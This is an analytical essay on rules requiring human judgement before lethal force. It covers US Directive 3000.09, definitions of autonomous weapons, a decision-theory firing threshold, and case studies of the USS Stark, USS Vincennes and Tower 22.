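# Human Judgement Before Lethal Force: Who Bears the Cost of Targeting Errors

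## What a human-judgement requirement is and who can be harmed by an error

A human-judgement requirement is a rule that a person must exercise judgement over a use of lethal force. Some versions require a person to approve each strike. Others allow a person to set limits in advance, such as an area, a time window and a type of target, and then let the weapon attack whatever it finds within those limits. Weapons that choose their own targets have existed for decades. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) lists landmines, missile interceptors and missiles that home in on enemy radar among them. Newer software can pick out a truck or a gun position in a camera image, which makes it practical to leave the person out of many more kinds of attack.

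Requiring human judgement before every strike takes time, and soldiers can die because of the delay. But it also gives someone a chance to notice that a targeted truck belongs to a farmer.

### One strike, step by step

A typical Ukrainian or Russian attack with a single first-person-view drone takes three to six people, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Each drone has a pilot, who steers the small aircraft by the picture from its camera. An operator watches the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer prepares the payload, and a commander decides whether to attack.

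Suppose such a crew is watching a road behind enemy lines. Military planners divide what follows into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. A reconnaissance drone sends back video, and somebody spots a truck, or software flags it. The crew fixes its position and tries to identify it. They keep it in view, because a truck that was alone a minute ago may now be parked beside a house. The human check comes next, when the commander reviews the identification, considers who else is nearby, chooses a weapon and approves or refuses the strike. After approval, the pilot flies the drone at the truck and can still turn away in the last seconds if the radio link holds. If jamming cuts the link, most current drones drop or drift off course. A drone with enough software on board could finish the attack with nobody able to call it back. Afterwards, another drone films the wreck. The film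 comes too late to help anyone in the truck, but the crew can use what they learn from it to stop another strike that would repeat the same mistake.

A person can intervene at any of these steps, but some interventions are more useful than others. The commander sees a picture and a label, and if the label was wrong from the start, approval may only pass the mistake along. For this reason, Lundgren and Wood think it matters which steps are automated. They worry much less about software that tracks a truck a person has already identified than about software that finds the truck and then hands the tracking to a person.

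### Arrangements between person and weapon

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human input. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the individual targets, or the specific group of targets, that an operator has selected. It may do nearly everything else itself, including searching for, identifying, tracking and ranking targets, timing the shot and homing in. Under the US definitions, a weapon ordered to destroy a particular formation of four tanks is semi-autonomous because the formation is a specific group. If the order is to destroy any tank of a certain model in a valley, the weapon is autonomous, because a model of tank is not a specific group.

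The difference between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons can be small. Some homing missiles lock on to a target only after launch, but the US military counts them as semi-autonomous so long as crews follow procedures that make it likely that the chosen target is the only one in the seeker's view. Their classification therefore depends as much on how crews use them as on their technical capabilities.

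A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets for people to approve, but does not fire weapons itself. The Pentagon's Maven Smart System was built for this kind of intelligence and targeting work, and CSIS reports that it became a formal program of record in March 2026. In principle, having a person approve each strike is the strictest form of human control, but how much judgement that person exercises depends on how much time they have and what other information they can see.

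Under human supervision, a weapon acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. If the operator hesitates, the strike goes ahead, whereas a strike that needs human approval would not. The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) lists the US Navy's Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome as systems that may allow for human control, but in which a person's ability to monitor and react falls far short of the machine's.

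When limits are set before launch, the person's judgement comes earliest. For example, a commander decides that any radar transmitting inside a given area during the next hour is a fair target, and has no further say. The commander is judging a class of situations, without anyone assessing the particular radar that is attacked.

Writers often call these arrangements "in the loop" (a person selects or approves the target), "on the loop" (a person supervises) and "out of the loop", but people use the terms inconsistently. The *Warfare* entry labels on-the-loop systems semi-autonomous, whereas the US military classes a supervised weapon that picks its own targets as autonomous.

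### Directive 3000.09

The best-known human-judgement requirement is in Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons, issued in November 2012 and revised in January 2023. The current text, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The original, *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), used the same phrase.

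The requirement does not oblige a person to approve each strike. The department defines an autonomous weapon as one that attacks without further intervention by an operator, and it sets out a procedure for approving such weapons, which would serve no purpose if a person had to approve every attack. The US government explained in 2018 that the "appropriate" level of judgement varies with the weapon, the kind of fighting and even the function within a single weapon. A commander can therefore meet the requirement before launch by judging that this weapon, in this area and against these targets, will do what the commander intends and the law allows. To support that judgement, the department also requires the weapon to be designed to complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, and to break off or get further input from the operator if it can't.

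The glossary addresses the trade-off between missing threats and killing civilians. Designers must minimise the probability and consequences of failures, and the US Department of Defense explains that this means reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not reaching the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets". The department therefore accepts some errors in order to have a weapon that works, as any force that fires at all must, but it gives no figure for an acceptable level.

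An "unintended engagement" is also narrower than a wrongful strike, meaning an attack on a person or object that was not a lawful target. The department's definition covers force against people or things that commanders or operators did not intend to target, along with unacceptable collateral damage. If a commander mistakes a wedding convoy for a column of fighters and orders an attack on it, the convoy is the intended target. The attack is then arguably not an unintended engagement in the directive's sense, even though everyone killed was a civilian.

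Autonomous weapons need a senior review on top of the ordinary process for buying weapons. Three officials must approve the weapon before formal development: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. It needs a second approval before troops receive it, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the under secretary for research and engineering. The reviewers check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to non-targets, that testing covers realistic conditions and enemy countermeasures, and that lawyers have examined the weapon. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

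Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the approval requirement. So are supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, crewed ships and vehicles, or deployed drones, provided they select only materiel (equipment) as targets. For bases and crewed platforms, the exemption covers attacks that are "time-critical" or that come in numbers meant to overwhelm the defence. Weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment are also exempt. All of these weapons must still meet the testing and human-judgement provisions. The exemptions are easy to understand, because a pause for approval is most dangerous during a missile salvo and a missile has nobody inside it. But aircraft are also materiel, and Lundgren and Wood point out that a weapon aimed only at materiel can kill the crew of a platform it destroys.

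As Lawfare explained, the directive bans no particular type of weapon and only determines which ones need the extra review. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that the department had not yet required any weapon to go through that review. People have misread the directive in opposite ways. A former Pentagon official whose office rewrote it recalled in War on the Rocks that advocacy groups seemed to think the department was stockpiling killer robots, while many inside the department believed that autonomous weapons were prohibited.

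Human Rights Watch (2023) agrees that human judgement is essential for complying with the laws of war, but criticises the revision for not clearing up the ambiguity of the 2012 wording. The criticism is partly fair, because a phrase flexible enough to cover both a sniper and a missile-defence battery gives outsiders little basis for holding a commander to account. A fixed rule would also cause problems, since requiring approval for every shot might suit the sniper but make the battery useless. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic points out that the directive binds only the Department of Defense and not the CIA, which has also used armed drones abroad.

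### The 2026 order to rewrite it

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, President Trump gave the department, which the memorandum calls the Department of War, 90 days to update the directive again and ordered annual reviews after that. The deadline was 3 September, and it is unclear whether the department met it. In a draft dated 3 November, Lundgren and Wood still quote the 2023 text as the American definition.

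The order followed a public dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to drop contract safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons. In February and March, the Pentagon took what Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* calls unprecedented coercive actions against the company. The definition of "fully autonomous" matters in this dispute, and there are at least three positions on it.

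CSIS wants a wider definition of "autonomous weapon". It argues that people still picture a drone or missile when they hear the term, while the choice to strike is increasingly made in the software that fuses sensor feeds and assigns targets. CSIS would count any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it sits in a munition or runs as the software commanding one. That seems a natural reading of the existing definition, which already depends on the human's role and not on hardware. But CSIS goes further when it says the directive should cover any agent inside the military whose actions can lead to a kill. That would include decision-support systems whose every recommendation goes to a person for approval, which CSIS's own definition leaves out.

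Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, would update the existing definitions but keep their structure. Lundgren and Wood think the common definition is already too broad for most purposes. They say that, read literally, it could cover a chatbot that picks out foreign civilians online and posts messages at them. They are just as critical of narrow definitions. Britain's defence ministry once reserved "autonomous" for systems able to understand "higher-level intent and direction", and could then say that it had no such weapons. Lundgren and Wood propose a plain base definition to which users add whatever matters for the case: which functions are autonomous, whether the targets are people or equipment, and whether the weapon is designed to kill. The expert group at the UN talks in Geneva agreed on its own definition this year, which is close to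 the American one but covers only lethal weapons.

The 2023 text does not require senior review for either a strike that software proposes and a person approves in a few seconds or one that a staff has studied for a week.

### Who an error can reach

A force can get a target wrong in two ways. A wrongful strike hits someone or something that is not a lawful target. A missed threat is a real and lawful target that the force attacks too late or not at all. Both errors can cause deaths, though the victims tend to be different people.

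The force's own soldiers are the most likely victims of a missed threat, because an enemy gun that isn't destroyed keeps firing at them. They can also die in a wrongful strike, when their own side mistakes them for the enemy. Rescuers are also at risk. After a US F-15E went down over Iran on 2 April 2026, the operation to recover its crew of two involved 155 aircraft and hundreds of personnel, according to CSIS. Allied forces face the same risks, and the firing side may also not know where they are. Ukraine's battlefield software, Delta, includes tools for telling friend from foe and tracking whose drone is where.

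An error can also harm the people the mission is meant to protect. For residents of Kharkiv, the error that matters is a defence that waits too long for approval. CSIS estimates that Russia's air campaign against Ukrainian cities in October 2025 used about 5,300 Shahed-type attack drones and 222 missiles.

The main risk to civilians near the fighting is a wrongful strike. Even a correct decision can hurt them, because debris from an intercepted missile can fall on them. They may well be the same people the mission protects, in which case they are also at risk if it fails to stop a real attack.

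The operator who gets the blame is harmed differently from the others, by prosecution, a ruined career or a bad conscience. The *Warfare* entry explains that a machine has no guilty mind on which to base criminal liability, so responsibility falls back on whoever chose to use it, which can seem unfair when the user could not have predicted what the machine did.

A rule requiring human judgement affects both how much harm there is and who suffers it. Suppose that when a person must approve every strike, a month's fighting kills nine soldiers and three civilians. Without the rule, it kills two soldiers and eight civilians. Dropping the rule saves two lives overall, but five more civilians die. Two people can accept these figures and still disagree about the rule. Someone who counts every death equally will want to drop it, while someone who thinks soldiers should carry risks to spare civilians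 may want to keep it.

Depending on the figures, there could also be no trade-off to argue over. A check that took no time and caught real mistakes would save civilians without putting soldiers at greater risk. If the check was slow and caught nothing, more soldiers would die, along with more of the people they were defending, without saving anyone.

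## Two kinds of error and the threshold for firing

Anyone deciding whether to shoot at an uncertain target risks a wrongful strike by firing and a missed threat by holding back. No rule gets rid of both risks, but decision theory has a simple rule for deciding whether to fire. It uses the probability that the target is a real threat, the loss from firing at something harmless, and the loss from leaving a real threat alone.

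### Deriving the rule

Call the probability p. Let C be the loss from a wrongful strike and S the loss from a missed threat, both counted in deaths for now. For simplicity, assume that firing always stops a real threat and that leaving a harmless object alone causes no loss.

If the force fires, it causes a loss only when the object is harmless. The chance of that is 1 − p, so the expected loss from firing is (1 − p)C. If the force holds its fire, it suffers a loss only when the threat is real, so the expected loss is pS. Firing is the better choice when

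(1 − p)C < pS

Adding pC to both sides gives C < p(C + S), and dividing by C + S gives

p > C/(C + S)

The fraction on the right is the firing threshold. The decision is to fire when the probability of a real threat is above it. The threshold is one half if the two losses are equal, and doubling both losses leaves it unchanged because it depends only on their ratio.

Suppose a truck is driving towards a checkpoint and won't stop. If it carries a bomb and the guards don't fire, four soldiers will die. If it doesn't carry a bomb, shooting at it will kill the driver for nothing. The threshold is 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2, so the guards should fire if they think the chance of a bomb is more than one in five. If five of the driver's relatives are also in the truck, the threshold rises to 6/(6 + 4), or 0.6. Guards who put the chance of a bomb at 0.4 would fire at the first truck but not the second, even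 though their evidence about the bomb is the same.

With a threshold of 0.2, guards who fired whenever p was just above it would kill an innocent driver almost four times out of five. Firing still minimises expected deaths, because slightly more than one shot in five would stop an attacker and save four soldiers. The formula covers only expected deaths, and the law can forbid a shot that would minimise them.

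The threshold also depends on how likely firing is to stop a real threat. If that probability is q, the threshold becomes C/(C + qS). Firing a weapon that will probably miss therefore requires stronger evidence, and a weapon that can't stop the threat should never be fired. The formula covers only the final choice of whether to shoot. Before that, a crew can often send a warning or take a closer look, which may change p without killing anyone.

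### Better sensors and moved thresholds

In an invented example, a force observes 1,000 objects, of which 100 are real threats. The base rate, the share of observed objects that are real threats, is 10%. Software gives every object a score, and the force fires at anything that scores above a cut-off. At the current cut-off, the software flags 95% of the threats and 5% of the other 900 objects, so the force misses 5 threats and makes 45 wrongful strikes.

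Moving the cut-off reduces one kind of error but increases the other. If the force lowers it, the software might flag 99% of the threats and 15% of the harmless objects, so missed threats fall to 1 and wrongful strikes rise to 135. If the force raises it, the software might flag 80% of the threats and 1% of the harmless objects, which makes 20 missed threats and 9 wrongful strikes.

This happens because some harmless objects look more like threats than some real threats do. If a farmer's truck carrying a long pipe scores higher than a rocket launcher under a tarpaulin, no cut-off can sort both correctly. A sharper camera might help the software tell them apart. If it let the software flag 98% of threats and only 2% of other objects, there would be 2 missed threats and 18 wrongful strikes, fewer of both than at the original setting.

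The base rate matters as much as the quality of the software. At the original setting, 95 of the 140 flagged objects are real threats, so a flag means a 68% chance of a threat. In a quiet district with 10 threats among 1,000 objects, the same software will flag on average 9.5 threats and 49.5 harmless objects, so a flag means a 16% chance of a threat. If the two losses were equal, the force should fire at a flagged object in the first district but not in the second.

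### USS Stark, May 1987

The crews of two American warships in the Persian Gulf made opposite errors in deciding whether to fire, less than fourteen months apart. Iran and Iraq had been at war since 1980 and were attacking merchant ships in the Gulf. The United States kept warships there to protect shipping, and Iraq was almost an ally.

The frigate Stark was patrolling international waters on the evening of 17 May 1987. A censored inquiry released by the US Navy (2018) and an account from the US Naval Institute, a professional association, describe the events minute by minute. An American radar plane was tracking an Iraqi F-1 Mirage fighter, and Stark's captain, Glenn Brindel, knew about the fighter for roughly an hour before the attack. At about 8:15 p.m. he told the officer running the combat information centre, the room where the crew tracks contacts and controls weapons, to watch it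 closely.

Stark's own radar picked up the Mirage at 8:58, 70 nautical miles away. By then the captain had gone to his cabin. At 9:02 the crew worked out that the plane would pass within four miles, and its radar locked on to the ship for several seconds. A minute later, an operator asked permission to radio a standard warning, and the officer in charge told him to wait. At 9:05 the Mirage turned towards the ship, but nobody in the room noticed. It launched an Exocet missile at 9:07 and another at 9:08, the same minute Stark sent its first warning. Both missiles hit, 20 to 30 seconds apart. Thirty-seven sailors died, and Stark never fired a weapon.

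The crew knew that this was an Iraqi military aircraft and that it could carry Exocets, but they didn't expect it to attack them. According to the Naval Institute account, Iraqi aircraft had flown 330 similar missions in the previous nine months, striking 40 ships but no American warship. But briefers had told Stark's officers that while a deliberate attack was unlikely, an indiscriminate one was a significant danger.

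Counting only deaths, a wrongful strike would have killed one pilot, assuming he flew alone, and the missed threat killed 37 sailors, so the threshold for firing is 1/38, or about 0.03. One attack in 331 flights is a probability of about 0.003, so even this low threshold would not have justified shooting at every Mirage that came south. But this plane had locked its radar on to the ship and then turned towards it, and by 9:05 an attentive crew would probably have put the chance of an attack well above 0.03. Counting only deaths leaves out the diplomatic damage of shooting down a friendly country's plane, which would raise the threshold.

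Stark's crew also had several options that would have hurt nobody. Three days earlier, another Mirage had approached the destroyer Coontz. The destroyer's crew asked the pilot to identify himself, turned the ship so that its weapons could fire at the plane, put a missile on the launcher and armed the decoys. The plane never turned towards Coontz. On Stark, one weapons operator had gone to the toilet, another weapons post was empty and the last-ditch anti-missile gun was on standby.

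Rear Admiral Grant Sharp, who led the inquiry, concluded that Stark's combat system could have defended the ship before the first hit if the crew had used it properly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*. Time's *Those Who Cannot Remember the Past…* (2012) reprints a House committee's less confident finding that nothing Stark could have done would have ruled out a hit, though several steps would have made one less likely. If the committee was right, q, the chance that firing would have prevented the deaths, was less than one. Even if q was one half, the threshold would still have been only about 0.05.

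Brindel had another explanation for his restraint. After the second disaster, he told an interviewer that an American warship had nearly shot down an Iranian 747 full of pilgrims, in 1985, he thought, and that defence officials had drilled the lesson into every captain in the Gulf. If he was right, commanders had learned from that near miss to hold their fire, and their caution contributed to a missed threat. But Brindel had left the Navy in disgrace by then, and naval officials could not immediately confirm the story. His account also doesn't explain why nobody was at the weapons controls.

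### USS Vincennes, July 1988

Rules of engagement are a military's orders about when its forces may fire. The Press' *U.S. Navy begins inquiry into Stark incident* (1987) reported that, days after the attack, Admiral Bernsen, who commanded the American ships in the Gulf, said the rules had not changed and his ships were not there to shoot down aircraft indiscriminately. The Navy then revised the rules to clarify that captains could act once an aircraft or ship showed hostile intent, and superiors stressed that captains did not have to wait to be shot at. In September 1987 the United States also warned airlines that planes that ignored its ships' radio calls could be at risk.

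On the morning of 3 July 1988, the cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. One of them had fired towards the cruiser's helicopter. In *The Fog of War*, the Navy's official historian, Cox (2018), writes that Captain Will Rogers had pursued the gunboats into Iranian waters against standing orders. Vincennes opened fire on them at 9:43. Four minutes later, Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai, 27 minutes late, from an airport that Iran's air force also used. Its path led almost directly over the cruiser.

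A crew member checked the airline schedule but missed the flight. Cox blames the dark room, a time zone difference and the flight's late departure. An operator then picked up a military identification signal, probably from a fighter on the ground, and attributed it to the airliner. The crew labelled the plane an F-14 fighter.

The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compares the ship's recorded data with what its crew reported and remembered. The table covers the period from the plane's identification as an F-14 to the missile launch.

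| Time | Distance and recorded altitude | What the crew believed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 9:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet | An operator reports a possible F-14 |
| 9:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The ship tells its headquarters it will fire at 20 miles unless the plane turns away; one officer calls out that it may be an airliner |
| 9:52 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet | The captain holds fire; some crew members later recall the plane descending |
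| 9:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | Reports of falling altitude begin late in this minute |
| 9:54 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet | Vincennes fires; it later reports that the plane was descending at 7,800 feet |

Flight 655 climbed throughout, inside its assigned air corridor, and transmitted a civilian identification code. The missiles killed all 290 people on board.

The inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the radar and computers had worked and that the crew had misread or misreported their screens. It attributed these errors to stress and "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expected an attacking fighter unconsciously fitted the evidence to one. *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (Dotterway, 1992), a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, put more weight on a mix-up between two aircraft and on too little feedback to correct it. Flight 655 had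 briefly carried the track number 4474 before the computers gave it another and then reused 4474 for a different plane. Cox writes that Rogers asked about 4474 and was correctly told that it was descending, but the number now belonged to an American jet far away.

Some of the inquiry's data fits the mix-up. The computer briefly showed track 4474 flying at 448 knots, and the crew reported 445 knots for the supposed F-14, while Flight 655 was actually flying at about 385. Rogers had announced his intention to fire before the second track 4474 appeared, which a critical article from the US Naval Institute raises as an objection. But he let the plane pass his 20-mile line without firing, so a later false report could still have affected the final decision.

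Fogarty concluded that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he had. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, agreed and thought the false altitude report was unlikely to have been decisive. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, also supported the decision but thought the report may have been pivotal.

### How far the new rules explain the second error

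Some evidence supports blaming the new rules. They were a direct response to the Stark attack and encouraged earlier defence, and the next year a captain fired too early. According to a US Naval Institute article on rules of engagement, Fogarty's inquiry listed "the thought of the Stark incident" among the human factors. Brindel thought the attack on his ship had probably influenced Rogers. The penalties may have mattered too, since any captain in the Gulf could see that missing a threat might end his career. The Navy reprimanded Brindel and his weapons officer, and both were to leave the service, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers*.

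But the old rules already allowed a captain to defend his ship against an imminent attack, and stated that the Navy did not intend "to absorb a first attack". The revision mostly changed the emphasis. If an F-14 really had been diving at Vincennes during a battle and ignoring every warning, a captain could have fired under either version.

The frigate Sides, about 18 miles away, operated under the same rules and shared much of the same radar data. Its captain, David Carlson, decided the plane was no threat. He noted that it was slow and climbing and gave off no fighter radar signals, and he knew of no case of an F-14 attacking a ship. He didn't tell Vincennes this because he assumed the more advanced cruiser had information he lacked. Carlson later became a harsh critic of Rogers, so there is reason for some caution about his recollections, but the inquiry also records that he judged the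 plane harmless.

The new rules probably lowered the threshold somewhat, but the larger mistake was in p, the estimated probability that the target was an attacker. Rogers believed it was almost certainly one, and someone that sure will fire at almost any threshold. Waiting longer might have helped, but only if the crew had used the time to recheck the altitude on their screens.

Base rates could have helped too, although they conflicted. At least 1,775 airline flights passed through one Gulf control centre in a single week that July, and ten civilian flights were due to leave Flight 655's airport that day. But of the 150 radio challenges that American ships issued in the month before, 125 went to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners, so a crew relying on its experience of challenges would expect a fighter. Most Iranian fighters weren't attacking anyone, although the gunfight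 below made an attack more likely than on an ordinary day. The probability of a threat is the chance that the plane was a fighter multiplied by the chance that such a fighter was attacking, but the crew seems to have assumed that if the plane was a fighter, it was attacking.

Silence on the radio was weak evidence that the plane was hostile, because an airliner might well not answer. Vincennes sent no warnings on air traffic control frequencies, and the pilot may not have been listening to the distress channels or may not have realised that the calls were for him. Yet Crowe wrote that Rogers was entitled to suspect the plane until someone proved otherwise, and that "the proof never came". The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* quotes him making the same point to reporters. Another US Naval Institute article says that it has long been normal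 practice in combat to require an aircraft to show that it is friendly.

Holding fire only when an aircraft is shown to be harmless amounts to choosing a low threshold. That can make sense if a mistake would kill one or two military pilots, but the threshold should be much higher for a plane that might be a full airliner. With 290 deaths from a wrongful strike and 37 from a missed threat, it is 290/327, or about 0.89, so a captain would need to be nearly 90% sure of an attack before firing. If he counted each passenger as a tenth of a sailor, the 290 deaths would count as 29 and the threshold would fall to 29/66, or about 0.44, which would let him fire even when the plane was more likely harmless than not.

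These death tolls are known only in hindsight. A missile might have killed more than 37 people on Vincennes, or nobody. C should be an average over everything the object might be if it isn't a threat, including a military plane on a routine patrol, so C gets closer to 290 as the chance of an airliner rises.

Both ships would have satisfied a rule that a person must decide whether to fire. Crowe noted that Aegis, the combat system on Vincennes, had never been advertised as able to identify a type of aircraft, and he called that a matter for human judgement. Fogarty thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data. A person in charge can therefore add an error as well as catch one. An autonomous weapon might still have shot down the airliner, since somebody would have had to program it to interpret the same silence, altitude and stray military signal.

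The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that the Pentagon afterwards planned to change how the ships displayed critical information about approaching aircraft. Like the sharper camera, a display that made it obvious whether a plane was climbing would help a crew both to spare an airliner and to recognise a real attacker.

### Adding a human check

In the earlier example of 1,000 objects, 100 are real threats, and the software flags 95 of them along with 45 harmless objects. Suppose a person now reviews every flag, can refuse the strike, and confirms 90% of the true flags and 30% of the false ones. These rates are invented, and real reviewers may do much better or worse.

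On average, the force now strikes 85.5 real threats, and its strikes on harmless objects fall from 45 to 13.5. Missed threats rise from 5 to 14.5, because the person wrongly refuses 9.5 strikes on real threats and never sees the 5 that the software failed to flag. Even a perfect reviewer can't reduce the number of missed threats if they can only refuse strikes.

Now suppose that the person is tired, rushed or simply trusts the software, and confirms 95% of everything.

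| Arrangement | Wrongful strikes | Missed threats | Share of strikes that hit real threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 45 | 5 | 68% |
| Person confirms 90% of true flags and 30% of false ones | 13.5 | 14.5 | 86% |
| Person confirms 95% of all flags | 42.75 | 9.75 | 68% |

The careless reviewer prevents 2.25 wrongful strikes, compared with 31.5 for the careful one, a loss of about 93% of the benefit. Approving 95% of true and false flags alike has the same effect as discarding one flag in twenty at random. The share of strikes that hit real threats doesn't improve, even though a person has approved every strike. The force still misses almost twice as many threats as before, even without counting any delay.

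The value of each check depends on how bad each kind of error is. The careful reviewer prevents 31.5 wrongful strikes but adds 9.5 missed threats, so the check reduces the total loss as long as a missed threat is less than about 3.3 times as bad as a wrongful strike. For the careless reviewer to reduce the total loss, a missed threat would have to be less than half as bad as a wrongful strike.

A high enough threshold could rule out firing even after the careful check. A target confirmed by that check has an 86% chance of being real, which is below the 89% threshold derived from the two ships' death tolls, so the force should not fire on a confirmed flag alone. With a threshold of 44%, it could fire at every flag without asking anyone, although the check might still reduce the total loss.

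A force should also compare the check with raising the software's cut-off, which takes no extra time. In the earlier figures, the higher cut-off led to fewer wrongful strikes than the careful reviewer (9 against 13.5) but more missed threats (20 against 14.5). A person is most useful if they have information that the software lacks, such as that the building on the screen reopened as a clinic last week.

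### Listing losses by party

Suppose that each wrongful strike in the example kills one civilian and each missed threat kills three soldiers. With the software alone, 45 civilians and 15 soldiers die, or 60 in all. With the careful reviewer, the expected deaths are 13.5 civilians and 43.5 soldiers, or 57 in all. The total hardly changes, but most of the dead are now soldiers instead of civilians. The careless reviewer has the highest expected total, with 42.75 civilians and 29.25 soldiers dead, or 72 in all.

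For this reason an analyst should list the expected losses for each group before adding them up. The example counts only soldiers as victims of missed threats. An analyst who does the same will leave out city residents, whom a missed drone may kill.

Adding the groups together requires a weight for each, even if every weight is one, and a single total does not show which weights the analyst chose. The threshold of 0.44 could come from a captain who counts each of 290 passengers as a tenth of a sailor, or from one who counts everybody equally and expects a small plane with 29 people on board. A passenger list could show that the second captain's estimate was wrong, but it would not change the weight the first captain gives each passenger.

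## What waiting for a human costs soldiers and the mission

The example of the careful and careless reviewers left out the time a human check takes. A ten-second check hardly matters to a drone crew that needs 15 minutes to reach a gun position, but a ship under missile attack may have less than 90 seconds to respond. Keeping a person in control can also make a weapon depend on a radio link, expose its crew to attack and limit how many weapons a force can use at once.

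### Seconds lost in ship defence

Many anti-ship missiles fly a few metres above the sea, so the curve of the Earth hides them until they are close. A radar 16 metres above the water can first detect a missile flying at 5 metres from roughly 25 kilometres away. At 300 metres a second, slightly below the speed of sound, the missile arrives in about 83 seconds. It comes 3 kilometres closer during each 10-second human confirmation. A missile three times as fast would arrive in about 28 seconds, and one confirmation would take more than a third of that time.

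Delay also gives the ship fewer chances to stop the missile. Suppose the radar needs 10 seconds to establish a track, and the ship's interceptors fly at 900 metres a second but can't hit anything closer than 3 kilometres. After each attempt, the crew needs 5 seconds to see whether it worked. Each attempt has a 70% chance of success, regardless of whether the others succeed.

| Arrangement | Where interceptors can meet the missile | Chance that the missile gets past them |
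|---|---|---|
| No human check | 16.5, 11.3, 7.3 and 4.4 km | 0.8% |
| One 10-second check of the target | 14.3, 9.6, 6.0 and 3.4 km | 0.8% |
| A 10-second check before every launch | 14.3 and 7.3 km | 9% |

If a person checks the target only once, this ship still gets all four attempts. Checking before every launch leaves it two and makes the ship about eleven times as likely to be hit. A rule could therefore require a person to judge the target without requiring approval for each shot at it.

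Checking each target individually becomes a problem when many missiles arrive together. If eight appear at once and one person spends 10 seconds on each, the last check ends after 80 seconds, when that missile is 1 kilometre from the ship.

Close-in guns such as the US Navy's Phalanx are the last layer of defence. Phalanx can reach only about 1.5 kilometres, which the missile in the example covers in five seconds. Nobody can usefully review a target in that time, so crews decide beforehand when to switch on the automatic mode and then supervise the gun. A slow operator then no longer causes a missed threat but may fail to prevent a wrongful strike. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) explains that a person can take some time to understand that the machine is doing something wrong and to work out how to correct it.

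At sea, it is often reasonable to let a gun fire without waiting for a human to approve the target. Hardly anything civilian flies straight at a warship at 300 metres a second just above the waves, so a human check would seldom catch a mistake. The crew still has to switch the gun on, which the crew of the USS Stark had not done.

### Tower 22, January 2024

Tower 22 is a small American outpost in Jordan, near the borders with Syria and Iraq. On 28 January 2024 an attack drone from an Iranian-backed militia hit the outpost's living quarters, killing three soldiers and wounding more than 70 people. The outpost's defenders had missed the threat, and the first explanations for the failure conflicted.

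The day after the attack, officials said the base had mistaken the drone for an American one returning from a mission, according to The New York Times' *Mix-Up preceded deadly drone strike in Jordan, U.S. officials say*. About a week later, The Washington Post reported an initial assessment that the base had probably not detected the drone at all, perhaps because it flew so low.

The Army's full inquiry reached a different conclusion. The Washington Post (2025) reconstructed the morning from a heavily redacted copy. Shortly after 4 a.m., the base received an intelligence report that a militia channel had posted about plans for a drone attack. At about 5:31, radar showed an unknown object approaching from the south. The watch team was using its best camera to follow an American drone coming in to land. The attack drone exploded at 5:35. Crew members told investigators they had seen no drone,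 only two objects they took for birds or thought were too far away to worry about. The inquiry blamed them for failing to assess the unknown object and did not find that they had identified it as friendly.

A human-judgement requirement did not cause this delay, because nobody was waiting for permission to shoot. The base had nothing to shoot with, only electronic systems for disabling drones or throwing them off course. Four months earlier, the Army's Middle East command had refused the base's request for a system that could shoot drones down, because only one was available and troops in the United States needed it to prepare for deployment. An autonomous weapon might have saved the three soldiers if the base had owned one, but it would have had to distinguish the attacking drone from the American drone landing at the same moment.

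The crew could also have sounded the alarm. It had about four minutes, and if 350 people had gone to the bunkers for nothing, they would only have lost some sleep, so even a small chance of attack was enough to justify sounding it. But an enlisted leader was in charge of the night shift instead of an officer, and the inquiry found that the crew "did not feel fully empowered to make important decisions". The crew was also exhausted, and its radars could not tell a drone from a bird. The Army later cut the night shift from 12 hours to eight. Better software for sorting radar contacts could have helped the crew without taking any decision away from it.

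Waiting for approval can also lead to deaths when the delay comes long before an attack, while a base is asking for equipment or for permission to use it. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, in a memo dated 5 November 2026, told officials to record any delay or denial of requests to use counter-drone systems as a "risk of inaction". Such records could give commanders better figures on missed threats, but to judge whether a refusal was a mistake, they would also need to know how often a quick approval endangered a friendly or civilian aircraft.

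### Drones and jamming in Ukraine

In Ukraine, the time a person spends deciding is usually a small part of the delay. Jajcay (2025), in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, collected figures during six months as a volunteer on a first-person-view drone team in the Donbas. In the best conditions, an attack took about 15 minutes from request to strike, so a 10-second human check would have been about 1% of that time. The team sometimes waited half an hour for a free radio frequency. A good mortar crew, also acting on a person's orders, could hit a target in less than five minutes.

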